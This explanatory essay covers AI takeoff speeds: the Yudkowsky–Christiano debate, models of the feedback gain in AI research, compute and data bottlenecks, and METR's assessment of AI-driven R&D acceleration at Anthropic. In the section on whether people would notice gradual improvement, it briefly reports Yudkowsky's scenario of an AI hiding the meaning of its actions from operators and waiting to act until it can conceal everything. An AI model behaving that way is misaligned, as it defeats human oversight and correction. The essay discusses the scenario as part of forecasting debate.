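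From that point Christiano expects acceleration that people can follow. AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If outside inputs are not causing the speed-up, this process is already supercritical. So Christiano can accept that there is a threshold, but he expects AI research to cross it while doublings still take months or years.

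Christiano isn't certain of this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents him as the heir to Hanson's gradualism, reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the 2021 exchange, he also said that takeoff would very likely be abrupt if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its capability, and then one day became willing. The ability would have built up unused, so the gain would jump when people started using it.

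### A missing piece

Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a nuclear pile, which behaves vastly differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. Similarly, he argued, a mediocre self-improver could come just before a great one and have little effect. He also objected that Christiano's "before" could mean five days as easily as five years.

The second point is good, but the numbers in the first support his argument less than they seem to. The two cases eventually differ enormously, but after 100 rounds one improvement has led to about 95 others at a gain of 0.999 and about 105 at 1.001. An AI with a gain of 0.999 would also be far better than mediocre. For an abrupt takeoff, the gain has to rise quickly from well below one to well above it.

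Yudkowsky thinks that a small change to an AI system could make the gain jump across the threshold. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs does not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also suggests that no earlier cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas carried a tenth of its transactions.

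Christiano agrees that individual projects often start working only when someone supplies a missing trick. He doesn't expect this at the frontier, where well-funded teams have already found the easy big wins. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to the move from single programmers to a large laboratory, and estimates that it amounted to a few years of progress at the old rate. On this account, jumps should become rarer as an industry spends more, unless the spending itself jumps. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

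Most of these examples, however, are leaps in performance, which need not change the gain. AlphaGo played much better than earlier programs but was no better at designing its successor. A trick that cut the cost of training tenfold would be a very large improvement, but if AI's role in research stayed the same, it would only move efficiency to a higher level. To push the gain across the threshold, an insight has to make AI much more useful for finding further improvements. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* has a better candidate, the point at which AI systems become able to do AI theory. The essay defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. An insight that did this for AI research could raise the gain in many areas at once.

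In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suggests that the next AI design has much less than a 50% chance of setting off an intelligence explosion, but that the chance of some design doing so over the coming decades is much higher. Researchers keep producing designs that search more possibilities than any earlier system of equal intelligence, or are more intelligent than any that searched as many, and none has set off an explosion so far. If this is right, a long run of ordinary results is only mildly reassuring.

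Yudkowsky also doubts that people would see the effects of gradual improvement. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because approval takes most of the time. An AI that could hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to avoid suspicion, and might act once it was sure of hiding everything. The point about approval is a fair criticism of Christiano's test, which uses world output. It applies less inside an AI company, which needs no regulator's permission to use AI on its own code and could notice the speed-up there even if it didn't show up in the economy.

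### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10% of their impact on the environment. The human brain, which evolution selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear plant.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Features of a technology often change abruptly when nobody is optimising them, but tend to improve steadily when engineers work on them. Since people build AI to be useful, its usefulness should rise more smoothly than that of primates. If general intelligence helps a great deal, designers will also accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak.

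Yudkowsky found this last claim very plausible but denied that it settled anything, since a company could put 100 times as much computing power into a weak general system as soon as it looked exciting. He also thought Christiano had explained why the jump happened but had given no reason to dismiss it. Natural selection made humans by adding fairly few genes to an ape, he argued, so there must be some small change to a mind that makes it capable in many fields at once.

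Yudkowsky is right that such a change is possible for brains, but that doesn't mean AI developers will come across one, or that they will do so late enough for it to matter. He acknowledged that gradient descent, which trains today's models by making many small adjustments to their weights, follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same history. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He concedes that progress is hard to quantify here, but sees no sign in brain sizes, tools or campfires that each advance took evolution ten times as long as the last. He argues that if intelligence was no harder to improve at the later stages, a mind able to improve itself should speed up. He predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning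 that such a mind either stalls without outside help or takes off. Some minds would fall between the two and improve slowly and steadily, but that border could be narrow, and they would be constantly moving across it.

This is evidence about how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is β in Jones's equation, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast the gain would rise. As Yudkowsky notes, natural selection did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations, so evolution lacked the feedback loop that matters for AI. The timing is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky treats the 10,000 years in which people went from mediocre at improving their mental systems to barely able to build AI as a very short time, comparable to a month of AI development. That is reasonable if AI's progress is measured against the pace of evolution. Christiano would measure it against the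 progress of the human researchers AI is overtaking, and by that measure the transition takes years.

### Hanson and the many small improvements

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson objected to the idea that one system could race ahead after one discovery. He argued that progress comes from many small improvements that spread through the whole economy. Yudkowsky describes a version of this position that he attributes to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. In this version, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so its gain is already about one, and replacing human brains with silicon need not change that. No single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress. Growth rises continuously as AI takes over more of the world's mental work, and Hanson predicts that the economy will eventually take between a month and a year to double.

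If a hundred separate improvements each add 0.01 to the gain, the gain creeps upward, because no single one can raise it much. Sharing smooths the rise further, since a laboratory that falls behind can copy what the leader has done. Yudkowsky describes how the developer of an improvement may also earn more by selling it to thousands of other AI projects than by keeping it, much as a novelist earns more by selling a book than by being its only reader.

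In Burtsev's model, laboratories that are each below the threshold can together be above it, so an industry that shares freely might cross it earlier, though more smoothly, than one that keeps secrets.

Yudkowsky replied that improvements do not always spread. Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because almost no human genes passed into chimpanzees. AI projects might similarly use designs too different to exchange parts, or keep their best methods secret. If the returns to one discovery are high enough, even brief secrecy could be enough for a laboratory only seven days ahead to gain an unbridgeable lead. Yudkowsky did concede that the shared scenario was "not completely unthinkable", persuaded by Hanson's argument and by the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared ideas.

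The industry has since developed in a way that doesn't fully match either man's view. *Lossy self-improvement*, a later essay on the gradualist side, argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. It also describes two or perhaps three laboratories becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. With so few leading companies, a single discovery could matter more than Hanson supposed, even if most progress still comes in small steps.

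### The last bottleneck

The gain could also jump without any brilliant discovery, simply because AI takes over the last part of the work that people had been doing. Suppose a research project consists of steps that follow one another, and AI makes a share f of the work instant while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 1−f of the original time, so research speeds up by a factor of:

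1/(1−f)

The formula gives a speedup of 2 when AI does half the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Going from 0% to 50% only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. The speedup grows without limit as AI's share approaches 100%.

Real AI takes some time to do its share of the work, f. If it works s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/((1−f) + f/s). The table compares instant AI with AI that is 100 times as fast as people. The last column gives the gain for the 100-times case, with a return to research of 1.2. Making AI 1% faster shortens only the part of the project that AI performs, so the gain is 1.2 times that part's share of the time the project now takes.

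| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up, instant AI | Speed-up, AI 100 times as fast | Gain, AI 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 100% | no limit | 100 | 1.20 |

Automating the last 1% of the steps raises the gain from 0.6 to 1.2, which takes it across the threshold. At 90% automation, a project spends almost all its time waiting for people, so faster AI hardly helps. These figures leave out that better AI may also take over more of the steps, which would make the true gain higher while that was happening.

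Yudkowsky could point to the last column, where the gain jumps, and Christiano to the one before it, where research is already 50 times as fast and the period is therefore not quiet. The final jump is also smaller if AI is not much faster than people. If AI works at ten times human speed, research is about nine times as fast when AI does 99% of the work and ten times as fast when it does all of it. *Takeoff Speeds* predicts something like this, with people still modestly improving the output when they finally leave the process. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses, or of how humans stopped contributing to computer Go.

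All these speed-ups depend on people moving to the work that remains. In a research group organised like a production line with ten equally staffed stages, output would not change if AI made nine stages instant and everyone stayed where they were, because the tenth would be as slow as ever. Output would then leap when AI took over the tenth stage. If the staff of the other nine had moved to the tenth, output could have risen up to tenfold before that, or about fourfold if crowding reduced their productivity as much as Forethought's λ of 0.6 implies.

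People can also redesign the work. When code takes almost no effort to write, a laboratory might run 50 rough experiments instead of asking its best researcher to choose a single good one. If changes like this halve the 10% of work that AI can't do, the speed-up is 20-fold instead of 10-fold. Reallocation makes the acceleration start earlier and easier to see. A quiet period followed by a leap is more likely where nobody can add staff to the slow stage or find a way round it, as with a mandatory review by a small committee.

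Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether the predicted doubling of research speed would still happen if journal editors stayed slow. Christiano answered that he was predicting the output of the whole system, including its actual bottlenecks. He said his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck.

### How fast progress is at the crossing

Both men could be right about the mechanism and still disagree about the warning, because growth takes time to respond to a higher gain. With AI's contribution to effort included, Jones's equation gives the change in g, the growth rate of efficiency:

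dg/dt = g[λ·g_X − β(1−k)g]

g_X is again the growth rate of outside effort. Suppose λ and β are both 0.6, g_X is 0.7 a year, and growth starts out steady at 0.7 a year with no feedback. The two terms in the brackets are then both 0.42 and cancel. As the gain rises, the second term shrinks and growth begins to accelerate. At k = 1 the second term is zero.

If the gain rises linearly from 0 to 1 over T years, the equation can be solved exactly, and growth at the crossing is z/(1−e^(−z)) times growth at the start, where z = λ·g_X·T.

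| Time for the gain to rise from 0 to 1 | Growth rate at the crossing, compared with the start | Efficiency then doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 11 months |
| 2 years | 1.5 times | 8 months |
| 5 years | 2.4 times | 5 months |
| 10 years | 4.3 times | 12 weeks |
| 20 years | 8.4 times | 6 weeks |

Efficiency doubles about every 12 months at the start. If the gain takes ten years to reach 1, anyone following the field will know long before the crossing that something has changed, as Christiano expects. If it takes two years, efficiency will be doubling every eight months at the crossing, but a burst of investment could also explain that. If it takes six months, there will be almost no visible change before the crossing. AI slightly below the threshold comes before AI above it in every row, even those with little warning, so continuity alone does not guarantee a warning.

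Growth lags far behind the steady-state formula, which puts it at twice its starting rate when the gain is 0.5 and ten times when the gain is 0.9. In the two-year case, growth reaches only 1.1 and 1.4 times its starting rate at those points, and in the ten-year case 1.4 and 3 times. Below the threshold, the second term in the brackets can only hold growth back, so the growth rate can't rise faster than 42% a year, compounded continuously. Even if the gain jumped to just under one on the first day and stayed there for two years, growth would reach only about 2.3 times its starting rate.

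A slow rise followed by a fast one may be more realistic than a straight line. Suppose the gain takes eight years to reach 0.5, then two more to reach 1 as AI removes the last bottlenecks. Growth would be about 1.6 times its starting rate after eight years and 2.5 times at the threshold. There would be some warning, but most of the acceleration before the threshold would come in the last two years.

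The equation lets a higher gain act only through later improvements, so it omits the immediate boost to research when AI takes over a task. If AI takes over tasks one at a time, that boost makes the approach to the threshold easier to see than it appears in the table. If one last task had been limiting progress, progress would jump at the same time as the gain.

The result also depends on investment, because only the product of λ, g_X and T matters. If outside effort grew half as fast, a ten-year rise would match the five-year row, with growth at 2.4 times its starting rate instead of 4.3. Growth therefore speeds up less before the threshold when investment is slower, unless the slower investment also delays the rise in the gain.

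A slow rise gives much more warning before the crossing than after it. If the gain keeps rising at the same pace and nothing else intervenes, the equation, taken literally, makes growth infinite about 1.9 years after the crossing in the two-year case and 2.4 years after in the ten-year case.

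## What limits growth after the threshold

In Jones's equation, growth becomes infinite within a few years if the gain keeps rising after it passes one. This result assumes that nothing lowers the gain and that each improvement immediately helps produce the next, but neither assumption is likely to hold for long.

If the gain is 1.2 for five rounds and 0.8 from then on, a batch of 100 improvements leads to 249 in the fifth round and fewer in each round after that. Progress speeds up for a while but doesn't explode, because an explosion requires the gain to stay above one long enough for improvements to compound many times over. Forethought thinks a software-driven explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but expects it to die down eventually.

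### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter loops

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats AI progress as a series of separate trips round the feedback loop, each of which takes some time. Growth then becomes infinite in finite time only under two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

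If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however strong the feedback is.

Ord illustrates the first condition with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI does all the research that keeps computers getting faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years, as in Chalmers's example of ever-faster machines. The table compares this with a loop that always takes two years, and with one whose time also halves but never falls below three months.

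| Doublings | Computing speed | Years if loops keep halving | Years with a three-month minimum | Years if every loop takes two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 | 20 |
| 20 | about a million | just under 4 | 7.75 | 40 |

With the three-month minimum, growth accelerates at first and then settles at 16-fold a year. It never becomes infinite, but it reaches a million-fold improvement less than four years later than it would if the length of each loop kept halving.

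Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In the model, research capacity became infinite after about four and a half years if each year's budget could buy, at the initial price, as much research capacity as the whole human field. With a tenth of that budget, it took about 11 years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and relied only on research capacity growing a hundredfold.

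Growth can be faster than exponential even when every loop takes the same amount of time. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would rise about 310-fold in the first year and 260,000-fold in the second, without approaching a vertical asymptote.

Whether growth is mathematically infinite is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ord compares two imaginary loops. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so A never becomes infinite. Yet if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after just over two years. In the second, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/*n* to A. Here A becomes infinite after about 100 years, but it rises by only about 14 in the first 13 years.

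In practice, each cycle of self-improvement probably has a minimum length. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that training runs can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly or making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far this can go. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model does not change. He finds it plausible that the growth rate would rise from a human-paced exponential to a much faster one, then level off. He adds that these limits do not make recursive self-improvement safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

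### Growth spurts

The gain itself can fall if AI improves only part of what determines efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose overall efficiency depends on the efficiencies of two processes, and AI can improve only the second, which initially accounts for 90% of the cost. The gain starts at 1.5 and is proportional to the share of the cost that AI can still reduce.

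| Efficiency of second process | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 75% | 1.25 |
| 6 times | 4 times | 60% | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 47% | 0.79 |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 8% | 0.14 |

The gain falls back to one once overall efficiency has risen fourfold, and improving the second process can never raise overall efficiency more than tenfold. Growth in overall efficiency stops accelerating earlier, after a rise of about 1.8-fold when β is 0.5, because each further improvement to the second process saves less of the total.

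Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. The researchers expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If AI later learns to improve the part that was holding progress back, another spurt could follow.

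A similar limit comes from tasks that AI can't do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency rises, the tasks left to humans limit research. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. If only capability rises, a company must spread the same chips over more tasks.

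The slower of the two improvements eventually determines the gain, so both must be fast enough for an explosion. An explosion can happen without full automation, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks quickly. Tadepalli's model produces an explosion in 49% of simulations, but it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Researchers have to test many of their ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below one, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort no matter how much labour is added.

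The ceiling could still be high. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times if the elasticity is 0.83, enough to make a year's progress in 12 days. But as research effort nears the ceiling, further improvements to AI add almost nothing to that effort, and the gain falls towards zero.

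Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more of it per employee, this suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu compared the relative price with computing power per employee in 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above one.

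Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the models have grown so much. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, their estimate was −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

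The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not affect the estimates if it stayed constant. But a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that number is the input the second version is meant to study. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

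Even the more optimistic result depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but a different calculation lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. This is so close to one, the value that separates a possible explosion from a bottleneck, that the true value could lie on either side.

Better judgement might replace some experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best human attempts to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

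This is evidence against the extreme case in which thinking can't replace computing power at all. But every experiment ran on a single chip, on tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the findings don't show whether good judgement can replace experiments on the scale of the largest models. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that halving the time on the same chip is not the same as needing half as many chips, because researchers learn from each result before choosing the next experiment.

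Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much labour and computing power its research teams receive. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost.

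### Training runs and data

Computing power for the final training run could be a separate limit. Past algorithmic improvements have mostly helped large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms increase capability only up to a point set by the size of the training run. Past that point, an AI system could keep discovering better algorithms, but they would not help until the company had more chips. This limit may be weaker than past progress suggests, because companies expected to have more computing power each year and so had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale.

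Data could also limit progress. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and coding, developers partly avoid the problem by having models attempt tasks and learn from automatic checks of the results. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a system can test a change and measure whether it helps. In biology, checking results often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore leave the feedback loop in AI research intact while slowing progress in many fields where people hope to use AI.

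### How much a temporary crossing could matter

In Jones's equation, research gets harder at a constant rate relative to efficiency, so a fully automated process that starts above the threshold stays there. Burtsev instead assumes that each research paradigm has a limit, and that this rate rises without bound as AI approaches it. The rate is twice its starting value halfway to the limit and five times its starting value 80% of the way there. The gain must eventually fall below one unless AI's contribution to research also grows without bound. A new architecture or training method could move the limit outward and start another period of compounding.

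The table compares Burtsev's four scenarios with a no-feedback baseline. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain a, which is one ingredient of the gain k. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way.

| Recursive gain a | Highest gain k | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
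| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With a recursive gain of 3, k rises above the threshold of one so slightly and briefly that the crossing could easily go unnoticed. Yet the later interval shrinks from 72 years to 12, because feedback continues to offset much of the growing difficulty even below the threshold. With a gain of 6, k falls below one between AGI and superintelligence, while with a gain of 15 it is still about 1.5 when AI reaches superintelligence.

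These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, but had no direct measurements of the recursive gain or of how quickly research gets harder. The intervals also depend heavily on where AGI and superintelligence are placed. If superintelligence were placed 70% of the way to the limit instead of 80%, the interval without feedback would be 32 years instead of 72.

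The intervals in the table also hold only if companies can build data centres as fast as the software needs them. In a separate illustration, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that capacity grows by about 25% a year. Companies that reached AGI with eight times the capacity it required would still need about ten more years to build enough for superintelligence, which would lengthen the shortest interval in the table from less than six months to a decade. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the wait would be about two years.

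## Measurements of the feedback in AI development

Nobody has measured the gain in AI research directly. The most explicit estimate, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, puts AI research below the threshold but moving towards it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A gain well below one can double the pace of progress, so this estimate doesn't show that the gain has passed one.

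### The return to research

The oldest estimates are of the ratio r, which equals the return to research when labour is the only input. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved in several areas of computer science with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Software had probably improved faster, so they concluded that r is likely above one, the threshold when research is fully automated. Forethought's central value for r is 1.2.

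The data allow a much wider range. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of one growth factor by the logarithm of the other gives the return to research:

| Efficiency multiplies each year by | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
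|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (pretraining, small scale) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 (pretraining, largest scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 (pretraining, earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 (whole training process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 (whole training process, 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Even fully automated research would stay below the threshold at the low end, but it would be far above it at the high end. Counting only researchers, as Eth and Davidson did, overstates the return if experiments matter and companies' computing power has grown faster than their staff.

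### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues expressed the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a number that a company could check. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, scores have risen by about 0.065 points for each 1% increase in training compute. They assumed that the same holds for a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency, and set the return to research at one because efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.

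The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of how close AI research is to that figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey reported in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a gain of about 0.56.

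That value is probably too high as an average for the period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and because it describes people's work, which is only one input to research. If the true figure is twofold, the same arithmetic gives a gain of 0.28. For the average gain to reach one, the rise over the 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold.

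But the average is a poor guide to the current gain. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the gain would have risen from 0.38 to 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The weakest input is the response of research effort to better AI, for which they say they have almost no evidence. The second weakest is the return to research. Their value of one relies on an efficiency estimate from 2024 and leaves out growth in the computing power used to run AI for research. That growth may now be substantial. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

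The gain can also be estimated from the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research effort that 1% more of that input would bring. Older work on trading training compute against running costs suggests that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more AI labour. If running AI took 10% of the research budget, the gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2, and a gain of one would require spending at least half the budget on running AI. No company publishes this share. The calculation also assumes that AI keeps doing the same kinds of work, so it would miss a jump caused by AI taking over a task that had been holding research back.

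### How much AI speeds up researchers

A randomised trial should be the best way to fill the largest gap. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It began another with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably lowered the measured speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time tasks properly when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

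Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but have worse problems. Developers in the first trial thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. People may also count the many extra tasks of little importance that AI lets them finish, so in 2026 METR asked technical workers about the value of their work separately from its speed. METR also reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also casts doubt on the fourfold figure. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed.

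Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to estimate the possible effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output would be the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times as high.

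Kwa found that this answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to yield eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, researchers will be coding nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. At an eightfold increase, the larger speed-up almost offsets the poorer substitution.

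The quality of the code matters more. AI-written code may take more lines to do the same job, and adjusting for this with a rough factor from METR's first trial lowers the estimate to about two. Researchers may also produce code that contributes little, perhaps because writing it with AI is fun. Kwa chose about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate but noted that others at METR disagree. Experiments also need computing power, so even a 2.8-fold increase in labour would speed up research overall only about 1.8-fold.

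### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had eleven weeks of access, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

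METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at released models could explain the data with a single jump. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

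METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

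Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was able to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark figures support the claim that Anthropic sped up, but the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up, which matters more for the gain, rests largely on METR's judgement.

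### What a doubled pace implies about the gain

An ECI score reflects computing power as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

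On the steady growth path, efficiency grows 1/(1−k) times as fast as it would without feedback, where k is the gain. A 2.5-fold increase in the growth rate corresponds to a gain of 0.6, and a threefold increase to 0.67. These figures assume that AI caused the whole acceleration. If other factors contributed, the gain was lower.

But growth is unlikely to be steady, which could make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a company suddenly starts using AI much more widely and its research effort triples, then returns to its old growth rate. With the earlier values of 0.6 for λ and β and outside effort growing at 0.7 a year, efficiency at first grows about twice as fast as before. This falls to 1.5 times as fast after one year and 1.3 times after two, because faster research has used up the easier discoveries sooner. Growth also takes time to respond when the gain rises, so the gain may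 already be higher than an estimate based on the current pace, and perhaps above one.

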